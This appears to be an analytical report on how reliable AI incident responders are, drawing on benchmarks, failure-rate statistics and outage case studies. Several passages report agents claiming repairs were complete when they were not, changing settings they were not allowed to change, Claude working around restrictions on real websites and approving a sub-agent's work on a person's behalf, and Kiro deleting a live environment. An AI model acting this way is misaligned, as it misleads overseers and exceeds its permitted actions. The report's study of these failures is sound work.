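The less often an AI responder fails, the less it matters that engineers can no longer replace it. Companies that use AI responders publish a lot about how fast these systems are and much less about how often they are right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, for example, give no success rate for Google's AI Operator. A single rate wouldn't be enough, because an AI responder has to find the cause, repair the fault, avoid doing new damage and recognize when to call a human, and it can be good at some of these and bad at others.

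### Evidence from companies that use AI responders

Google's best evidence comes from A/B tests, which compare incidents where engineers had a tool with similar ones where they didn't. When engineers received an AI-written hypothesis about the cause, with steps for checking it, the average time to mitigate fell by 10%. Another tool builds a dashboard of the most relevant evidence for each incident, and Google credits it with cutting that time by about 44%. That figure covers only the incidents the tool supports, which may be the easier ones, and Google doesn't say it came from an A/B test.

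Neither figure measures how often the AI was right. If a correct hypothesis halved the time to mitigate and a wrong one made no difference, the AI would need to be right only one time in five to produce a 10% cut. It would need to be right more often if wrong hypotheses wasted engineers' time. Both figures also come from engineers working with AI, so they can't show what would happen if those engineers lost the skill to recognize a wrong hypothesis.

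At Anthropic, Claude is the first to respond when the system that tests and releases the company's code breaks. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four. The engineer who built this agent says it isn't always right the first time, but gives no error rate.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm, and the on-call engineer replied with a single sentence. Of the agent's steps, 96.9% only read data, so a mistake in them rarely breaks anything. For ambiguous judgments, the team asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence.

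Somarouthu also mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers over thousands of completed runs. That might mean engineers correct roughly one run in ten, but a bad run may need several corrections, and engineers can't correct mistakes they don't notice.

Palcuie divides incident response into observing, interpreting the observations, deciding and acting, and calls Claude superhuman at observing. In one incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had read two pages of them.

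Claude was much worse at working out what the observations meant. It misread the graph of the lost cache, and it settled on a single cause too quickly when drafting postmortems. The team now tells it to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, which helps but doesn't always work. Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, and Anthropic has released several better models since.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run is quite similar to being on call, since the agent has to notice when something goes wrong in a system that is supposed to keep running. But these figures are the company's own estimates, and they cover only tasks its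 staff chose to give the agents.

### Finding the cause

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems with known answers, give clearer success rates. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 59 recorded incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A model searches an incident's records and lists the components it identifies as causes. It scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so a model that lists the only true cause and one component that wasn't a cause gets 50%.

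In May 2026, the best model on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 47%. By late November, the top score was 56.2%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Because naming components that weren't at fault lowers the score, GPT-5.6 Sol must have found every cause in at least 56.2% of its attempts. In May, longer investigations didn't produce better scores. Models that kept investigating tended to list symptoms as causes.

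Scores on OpenRCA, an older benchmark of 335 recorded failures, have roughly tripled. When it appeared in 2025, the best result was 11.3%, from Claude 3.5. LLM Stats now lists only one OpenRCA score, 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *DataTrace* (2026) still put strong models well below 50%.

Benchmark designers often leave out the easy cases, so their results don't show that AI responders misdiagnose half of real incidents. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), for example, aimed the tasks in *Incident-Arena* at the weaknesses of the best models. On the other hand, Palcuie objects that some benchmarks present a tidy problem in a clean prompt, which is nothing like being paged at 3 a.m.

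In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to make the problems messier by breaking live systems in 90 ways and adding unrelated disturbances, such as programs that crashed and recovered by themselves. Agents using models from early 2026 diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems. They were good at diagnosing faults in the application itself, but much worse at some others, including faults in the operating system or hardware.

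One of the hard problems begins with a brief strain on the processors while the system is very busy. Requests time out, so the programs resend each one up to 30 times. These retries keep the system overloaded after the original strain has ended, so an agent that looks for something still broken may find nothing.

A company also can't assume that the top model on a benchmark will be best for its own systems. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) checked three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems, and argues that the method with the best overall average may not be the best on a particular system.

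Even a correct diagnosis may rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which agents named the right service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from the fault to the symptoms only 61.5% of the time. This matters when a human has to approve the diagnosis, because they judge it by the evidence.

Lu and colleagues also studied 5,000 investigations. In one, the agent reached the faulty service after about 40 steps, didn't look at its measurements, and then blamed the service where the symptoms appeared. Adding automatic checks for mistakes like this raised the agents' accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Some of today's failures may therefore be fairly easy to prevent without a better model.

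### Repairing the fault

An agent can find the cause and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 302 incidents created in a demonstration online shop. The strongest models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. For example, a model could correctly diagnose that a service is failing because it can't look up the network addresses of other services, then propose restarting the service, which would leave the address lookup broken.

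Clark and colleagues' agents did slightly better at repair than at diagnosis, fixing between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems. Qi and colleagues measured repair by checking whether a proposed plan named a valid action and target, while Clark and colleagues let the agents work on a live system and checked whether it recovered. These agents could try a fix and see the result, so they didn't always need the right diagnosis.

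Fu and colleagues set a stricter test and used newer models. Agents had an hour to repair one of three realistic business applications. The researchers then tested the repair by keeping traffic running, restarting the service or triggering the fault again. They also checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed anything it wasn't allowed to. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

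Agents often made the right repair and still failed the trial. They typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of the 3,000 trials they carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of work was still clearing. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had kept changing settings that were already right. Letting models reason for longer raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, and more than doubled the cost.

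In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. A company that marks incidents resolved when the alert clears would count many of these as successes. Microsoft's figure of 1.5 million processed incidents would be much better evidence of reliability if someone had checked what happened afterwards.

*DiagDBench* (2026) describes a similar failure in a film database that had slowed down. An agent using GPT-6 Astra noticed that background jobs kept submitting updates. Over four rounds it cleared the stuck sessions but never dealt with the jobs, so the problem continued.

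### Causing damage and knowing when to stop

Some wrong repairs, such as an unnecessary restart on a quiet night, do no harm, but others create a second problem. In 448 of the failures that Fu and colleagues studied, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. They had detailed records for 439 of these, and in 261 of those the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Google's fixed set of permitted tools would prevent some mistakes like these, but an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong service.

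*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested what agents do when an instruction is vague. The tests covered 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old files or undoing a release, with each instruction written in 32 versions, only one of them fully explicit. An agent could ask what was meant, refuse or go ahead. When agents went ahead, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warning them that the job affected a shared live system hardly made them more cautious.

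These rates apply to agents that were given deliberately vague instructions and didn't need anybody's approval. Alerts are vague too, because they report a problem without specifying what to change. Human approval may not be a strong safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves nearly all of them can easily miss the ones that don't.

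When engineers are the fallback, perhaps the most important ability of an AI responder is calling them at the right time, since they can't take over an incident they don't know about. In 756 of the failures in Fu and colleagues' study, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. On tasks with several faults, agents often applied only part of the repair, and they declared 549 of these 595 partial repairs complete.

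Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report covers cases that had already gone wrong, so it can't show how often Claude stops when it should. It is still relevant to incident response because AI responders often meet restrictions too, and that is usually a good time to call a human.

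AI Operator's rules for calling a human work when the agent detects that it is stuck or the alert keeps sounding. They don't trigger a call if the agent is confident in a wrong diagnosis and its action happens to silence the alert.

### How much a clean record proves

Even if these problems become rare, a company would need to know that they are rare before it could safely let its engineers lose their incident-response skills. The obvious evidence is a long record without failures.

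Let p be the share of incidents on which the AI fails, and assume that one incident has no effect on the next. The chance of handling n incidents without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

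p ≈ 3 / n.

If an AI handles 1,000 incidents without a failure, the statistical rule of three lets a company be 95% confident only that the AI fails on less than 0.3% of incidents.

| Failure share to rule out | Clean incidents needed | Years at 100 incidents a year | Years at 1,000 a year | Years at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
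| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 3 |

The AI also has to be considerably better than the level the company wants to prove. An AI that fails on 0.1% of incidents has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 of them without a failure. For an even chance, its failure rate has to be about 0.023%. If it fails once, the company can still prove the level, but it needs about 4,700 incidents in total instead of 3,000.

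Whether this is good enough depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents a year, if lack of practice adds $50,000 to the cost of each failure, practice stops being worth its price once the AI fails in fewer than 0.6% of incidents. The company could establish that with 500 incidents in a row without a failure, which would take six months. If lack of practice adds $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.03%, and the company would need 10,000 such incidents, which would take ten years. A company can therefore find out fairly quickly whether it can do without practice if failures are cheap, but not if they are expensive.

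A clean record made up mostly of routine incidents is also weak evidence about serious ones. If only ten of the 1,000 incidents were serious, an AI that fails on 26% of serious incidents would still have about a 5% chance of handling all ten correctly. A company would most want skilled engineers for those serious incidents.

The calculation also depends on reviewers noticing every failure. If they catch only half, 1,000 apparently clean incidents rule out failure shares above 0.6%, not 0.3%. Google uses its human-verified answers to estimate how far it can trust software-generated labels for other incidents. Reviewers whose skills have faded would probably miss more failures, so the AI's record would look better even if the AI had not improved.

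### Why past records lose their value

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied a more extreme version of this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered programs such as those that control airliners, for which the target can be fewer than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a program for that long.

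They also showed how little a clean record says about the future. Suppose people start out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate r and treat every rate as equally likely. The program then runs for t hours without failing. A program with rate r would do this with probability e^(−rt), so low rates now look more likely than high ones. Averaging over all the rates with these weights, the chance of another t hours without failure is

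∫ e^(−2rt) dr / ∫ e^(−rt) dr = 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to incidents. After an AI responder handles 1,000 incidents without a failure, someone who started with no other information should give about even odds that it will handle the next 1,000 without one.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, including good development methods, the history of similar programs and the use of several versions written by separate teams. They doubted that any of it was strong enough for such extreme targets. Separate versions, for example, tend to fail on some of the same difficult inputs.

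An AI responder doesn't have to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. For many companies, a failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent, and a very large company could test for that. But testing can prove this only if the AI and the systems it manages stay roughly the same, and both keep changing.

If a team has 1,000 incidents a year and its vendor replaces the model every three months, each model handles only 250. Even if a model never fails on those, its record can only rule out a failure rate of 1.2% or more. A new model is usually better on average, but it may fail in different ways. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the two GPT-6 models ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures, compared with under a tenth for most of the other models. A team that switched to one of the GPT-6 models might need to watch for different problems.

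The services change too. If the volume of code grows as Google expects, an AI responder could soon be handling systems very different from those its track record is based on.

Replaying old incidents, as Google does every night, is the best way to judge a new model's reliability, because the model can build up a long record before it touches a live system. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the engineer. The agent may also have already seen the answer. Anthropic's agent reads a log of every resolved incident before it starts an investigation, so a fair replay would have to hide the relevant entry.

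Breaking a live test system, as Clark and colleagues do, avoids both problems. Their software can combine faults and services in 3,623 ways, not counting added disturbances or second faults. If an agent repaired all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.08%. But this would apply only to the kinds of fault the researchers had thought of, and many combinations are too similar to count as independent tests.

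### How engineers compare

People rarely have to meet this standard of proof. If an engineer handles 50 incidents in a year without a mistake, the same calculation shows only that the engineer's failure rate is below about 6%. Few companies keep such records, so a company that demands proof of 99.9% reliability from an AI responder is asking for evidence it has never had about its own staff.

Fu and colleagues cite one direct comparison, from DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database problems published in July 2026. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. The administrators still failed about once in fifteen attempts. Later models may have narrowed the gap.

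The comparison also involved people who do this work for a living. A company that has used an AI responder for five years would have to rely on engineers who are out of practice and might do much worse. Even when engineers are no better on average, they have the advantage of making different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice what one of them has missed.

Rapid progress may make the remaining failures very rare. If the AI's failure rate halved every year, it would fall from 1% of incidents to 0.1% in a little over three years. Scores on diagnosis benchmarks have improved a little more slowly than that, with the best ITBench-AA score rising by only about nine points in six months. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October.

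However, proving a failure rate of 0.1% takes ten times as many incidents handled without failure as proving 1%, and frequent new models leave less time to collect them. AI responders could easily become very reliable before anyone can prove it from a single model's record, so a company would have to rely on the trend from one model to the next. That trend may be a good guide to ordinary incidents, because each model handles hundreds of them. There is hardly any trend for the rarest and most expensive incidents, because a company may see only one of them in several years.

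## Outages in which the automation itself failed

No company has enough severe incidents to build a record of them, but some publish detailed reports on the ones they have had. These reports describe what people had to do when automation failed, which gives some idea of whether an AI responder could have done it instead. Most of the automation was ordinary software following fixed rules, but companies had come to depend on it, as they may come to depend on AI responders.

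Automation can fail in at least four ways. It can face a situation it wasn't designed for, or it can fail silently. A common-cause failure can disable both a system and the means of repairing it. Automation can also cause or worsen an outage while trying to fix or protect something. Large outages often involve several of these failures.

| Outage | What the automation was for | How long it lasted | Main types of leak |
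|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Keeping the addresses of servers up to date | 14.5 hours | Outside the design, silent failure, harmful repair |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Blocking dangerous commands and withdrawing unhealthy servers | About 6 hours | Common-cause failure |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Driving taxis, with remote staff to confirm some decisions | Until the next afternoon | Outside the design |
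| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Making changes to a live system | 13 hours, by the press account | Harmful repair |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Moving traffic away from lost capacity | Nearly 24 hours | Outside the design, harmful repair |

### A deleted address at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Programs that use its DynamoDB database find it through DNS, the internet's address book. These addresses change whenever AWS adds machines or machines fail, so software keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

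AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the automation failed. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply the plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the one in force.

AWS had built three copies of the automation so that the failure of one wouldn't matter, but this failure came from two of them interacting. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy was running unusually slowly while another applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the new plan with its own older one. The other copy's clean-up then deleted that plan as too old. This removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region and left the system in a state that none of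 the three copies could repair.

Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes. They then had to get some of their own tools working again, and restored the records 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. A current AI responder could plausibly have found the empty record faster, since these agents are best at searching through large amounts of data. To repair it, the agent would have needed permission to override the normal automation and change the records directly, which is far riskier than permission to restart a program.

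The outage continued for another twelve hours because losing the database had disrupted other systems. One of these manages the physical servers that customers rent. It holds a temporary "lease" on each server, which it has to renew every few minutes through a check that depends on the database. By the time the database came back, many leases had run out. The system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back in the queue, so it could not catch up.

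AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several fixes before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines to clear the queues. All the leases were back about three hours after the database recovered.

It is harder to say whether an AI responder could have done this. Limiting work and restarting machines are ordinary mitigations, so a good agent might have tried them. But Clark and colleagues' test agents struggled with a similar fault, an overload sustained by retries. An agent might also have stopped too early, as many did in Fu and colleagues' tests. New servers were starting again by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings left many without a working connection until mid-morning.

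Because of that backlog, AWS's load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, began using new machines before those machines had received their network settings. Health checks failed on equipment that was working, so the automation removed it from service, put it back when the next check passed, and removed it again. This extra activity slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off the failover, and the connection errors stopped.

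To do that, the engineers had to conclude that a safety mechanism was causing the harm. An AI responder could probably reach the same conclusion from the data, but a company would take a considerable risk by letting an agent disable safety mechanisms without asking anyone.

AWS's support site failed silently the same night. It moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the system that looks up customers' accounts if requests to that system failed. But the system returned invalid answers, so the bypass didn't start and the site blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours. A company that relies on engineers to back up its AI responder has the same problem, because an AI that gives wrong answers is much harder to detect than one that has stopped answering.

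### Repair tools on the failed network

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to assess the backbone's capacity, and the command disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool to block damaging commands, but a bug stopped it from working.

A second piece of automation made this worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their location to the internet when they can't reach a data centre, since that usually means their own connection is bad. This rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site stopped announcing itself at once. Nobody could find Facebook, even though the DNS servers were still running.

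Facebook (2021) reported the next day that its engineers could not connect through the normal network or the separate emergency network. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centres, which are designed to be hard to enter and contain equipment that is designed to be hard to modify. Richard (2022), an engineer at Facebook's parent company, Meta, said in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

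An AI responder working over Facebook's network could not have carried out the repair, however good its diagnosis. The repair needed someone at the machines who knew how to work on them without the usual tools. An agent on a laptop might have advised that person, if it didn't need Facebook's network to run.

Switching everything back on was also dangerous. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook says its engineers knew how to raise the load gradually because of its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never rehearsed the loss of the backbone, so practice on smaller failures seems to have helped with a larger one. Facebook was judging its own programme, and there is no comparison with a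 company that didn't hold drills. This is still some of the better evidence for the fallback argument, though it concerns skill gained from planned drills rather than routine incidents.

### Whether an AI responder survives the loss of its provider

Besides a working model, an AI responder needs a computer to run on, a network connection, access to logs and a way to sign in to the failing systems. A large cloud outage can take away any of these.

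The AWS outage of October 2025 also knocked ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times article reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. A company whose AI responder ran on another provider's model might still have been stuck, because AWS's service for issuing temporary credentials returned errors for the first hour and a half, and many customers could not sign in to the console where they manage their systems. An engineer would have had the same trouble getting access.

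Somarouthu's agent at Amazon depends on the system it monitors. The team runs the path that carries every request from Kiro's products to the AI models, and the agent runs on one of those products. In the incident that the agent diagnosed in under 14 minutes, only one model's responses were stalling, so the agent could still work. If the whole path failed, the agent would presumably fail too, unless the team has given it another route. Kiro's models come from several companies, but Amazon hosts them all on Bedrock, so switching models would not help if Bedrock went down.

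A short calculation shows why this matters. Let u be the share of the time that an AI responder is unavailable for reasons unrelated to the service it looks after. Let c be the share of the service's outages whose cause also disables the AI. When the service fails, the chance that the AI is missing is

c + (1 − c) × u.

Suppose u is 1% and c is 10%. The AI will then be unavailable in 10.9% of outages, even though its vendor can truthfully advertise 99% availability. If the vendor cuts u tenfold, to 0.1%, the AI will still be unavailable in 10.1% of outages. Moving the AI to separate infrastructure helps much more. If c falls to 1% and u stays at 1%, the AI will be unavailable in only about 2% of outages. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own c by checking which of its past outages would have taken the AI down too.

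The outages in that shared group are likely to be large, which is a strong reason to keep some people in practice. But the people who need the skill mostly work at the cloud provider. AWS's engineers had to repair the database, while many customers could only wait, however skilled their own engineers were. Customers who already kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those, although the copies had fallen behind. For most companies, surviving a cloud outage depends more on how they designed their systems than on how well they diagnose faults.

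### Too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

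Waymo hasn't published the real numbers, but suppose its remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises this to thirty, the queue grows by twenty a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait an hour. Even if the staff know exactly what to do in every case, there are too few of them to keep up.

The cars may also have had trouble reaching anyone, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile networks. The article warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block the streets in an earthquake or a fire. Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. It resumed service the following afternoon, according to Friedman's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

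AI could plausibly have answered most of those requests. Waymo responded with more automation and began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The case supports the equilibrium argument in one way, because the human check had become the bottleneck.

But the same surge could happen to an on-call team. Google estimates that an engineer can handle at most two incidents in a twelve-hour shift. If an AI responder that normally resolves twenty incidents per shift goes down, the team needs ten engineers. A company with only two would be overwhelmed even if both were in perfect practice. The fallback argument is usually about skill, but a company that has let its engineers' skills decline has probably reduced their number too.

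### Repairs that cause outages

The clearest reported case of an AI agent causing an outage, and also the most disputed, occurred in December 2025. Engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to four people familiar with the matter, cited in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarizes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one small but entirely foreseeable.

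Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. An engineer's role had the wrong permissions, and Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It received no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

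Amazon's explanation is probably true but incomplete. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and the engineer had broader permissions than expected. This explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did, and Amazon's reply doesn't mention the deletion. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, though most would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is useful only if that person can recognize a bad plan.

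Neither account explains what took 13 hours, so it's hard to judge whether an AI responder could have repaired the damage. Agents are good at work like rebuilding an environment from stored instructions, but recovering data or settings that nobody had stored would be much harder.

Telling an agent to ask first isn't always enough either. In a case Reed describes, someone told Claude to add a translation and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude passed the job to a second agent, then approved that agent's work on the person's behalf, and the change caused an incident. Reed collects such stories from people at many companies, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

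Ordinary automation can do harm in the same way. Microsoft 365, which includes the company's email and office software, had an outage that began on 12 November 2026 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that the gateway servers for email had contained a hidden defect since July. The defect did no visible harm until a failover sent traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, to the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of use. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

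Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds that maintenance and the extra Teams traffic coincided with the busiest hours in North America. The system should have coped with all three, but the defect made servers freeze under heavy load. The service then automatically redistributed traffic. This usually helps when a few servers fail, but here it would have put more load on the remaining servers, making them more likely to freeze too.

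An AI responder could probably have connected the Teams failover with the first frozen servers, since the failover was a recent change. Restoring the servers was evidently harder. Ticong (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause*, attributes the outage to failures in the recovery as well as to the defect. Microsoft had an outage of almost a day even though it sells an AI responder that serves thousands of its own internal services, but that responder may have had no part in running email.

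Other failures that month may have come from patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI models now find these flaws faster than companies can test the patches. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked badly applied patches to outages at several banks and at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. EconoTimes reports that the NSA publicly attributed its problem to planned maintenance and that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware. Neither explanation rules out a faulty patch.

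Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems it will affect. Engineers who approve an AI responder's repairs have the same problem. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse. He didn't consider them a failure of implementation, and he expects the surge in patches to subside once companies have fixed the underlying flaws.

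Hochstein fears an incident that AI agents keep making worse while engineers try to stop them. Of these cases, the load-balancer failure at AWS comes closest, because simple automation kept removing healthy equipment for hours. Engineers could end it by turning off one feature because they knew exactly what that feature did. They might find it harder to predict the effects of stopping an AI agent halfway through a repair.

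### What the published reports leave out

All these outages became public because something went badly wrong. AWS promises a public report only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", so nobody writes about it when its automation replaces a failing machine. Successful fixes by AI responders go unreported too, so the scarcity of public reports in which one resolved a major outage alone may partly reflect what companies choose to publish.

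The largest study of automation in incident reports has this problem. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 reports on software incidents, for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "retry storm", then narrowed the 459 results to 189. Nash recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution. It often had more than one of these roles. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents.

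Automation may need human help with far fewer than three in four problems, because public reports cover only the problems that became incidents. Suppose automation handles 10,000 problems and fixes 9,900 of them without an incident. The other 100 become incidents with public reports, and people have to intervene in 75 of those. People would then have intervened in 75% of the reported incidents but only 0.75% of all the problems. Nobody knows the true figures, because companies don't publish how many problems automation fixes without an incident.

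The keyword search adds another uncertainty, since a report may describe automation without using any of the chosen terms. Even a random sample of 189 reports would give the 75% a margin of error of about six percentage points, though this is small compared with the possible effect of the missing successes. The study also dates from October 2024, before AI responders were common, so it describes older automation that could not investigate an unfamiliar fault. Its finding that automation can help and hinder in the same incident, as it did at AWS, is better supported.

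Some failures are also missing from the public record. The Kiro interruption became widely known because people spoke to a newspaper, and similar cases at other companies may have stayed private. A run of well-known outages can give a false impression of a trend. Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, received 6.4 million reports in the US during one week of November 2026. But Downdetector's head of research saw the cluster as partly a coincidence and pointed to a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *The whole internet screams at once*).

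How companies treat automation after it fails gives a rough idea of how useful they think it is. AWS switched off its DNS automation worldwide, but only until it could fix the fault and add protections. It turned the load balancers' automatic failover back on four and a half hours after engineers had disabled it, and planned to limit how much capacity the failover could remove at once.

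## What earlier automation did to the people who ran the machines

AWS kept its automation after the outage, as most industries have, so people who once did the work by hand had to do something else. Seven cases show what happened to them and their skills. Lift operators, telephone operators and flight engineers are gone or nearly gone. Airline pilots and reactor operators still have their jobs, though machines do much of the work. System administration and COBOL programming continue, but fewer people have the deeper knowledge. In each case it matters who kept that knowledge, how long people have to respond to a failure, and whether the machine has a safe state in which it can wait for repair without harming anyone.

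### Lifts and telephone exchanges

The economist James Bessen studied how many of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census automation had eliminated by 2010. Only one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation, according to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives telegraph operators as an example of obsolescence.

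An automatic lift that breaks down normally stops. The passengers are stuck, but they can usually wait for a mechanic, who doesn't need to know how operators used to line the car up with the floor. Lift mechanics were a separate trade before automation, and they still repair lifts every day, so losing the operators' skill did little harm. Even so, according to Fox News, the automatic lift dates from 1900 but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one.

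Bessen's count understates what automation did, because an occupation stays on the list as long as a few people still do it. One example is telephone operators, who connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T didn't begin to introduce it until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that nearly every other activity in the company depended on the operators, so AT&T first had to adapt the business and the machines to each other. Automatic switching was also cost-effective only in larger markets until the technology improved.

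Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanized more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that mechanized at different times. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but employment among later generations of young women did not fall, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all ten years later.

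In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), demand for workers falls sharply when a technology covers all of a job's tasks, as automatic switching did. When it covers only a few, workers spend more time on the others, and demand may fall less or even rise. On-call engineers also design and build software, so under this model their jobs could survive AI responders even if they lost their incident-response skills.

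*Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) points out that automation often replaces the routine jobs in which young adults start their careers. When telephone operating was automated, young women who couldn't become operators could become typists instead, and the telephone network was no worse for it. Engineers who never handle routine incidents early in their careers can also find other work, but the company may later need the experience those incidents would have given them.

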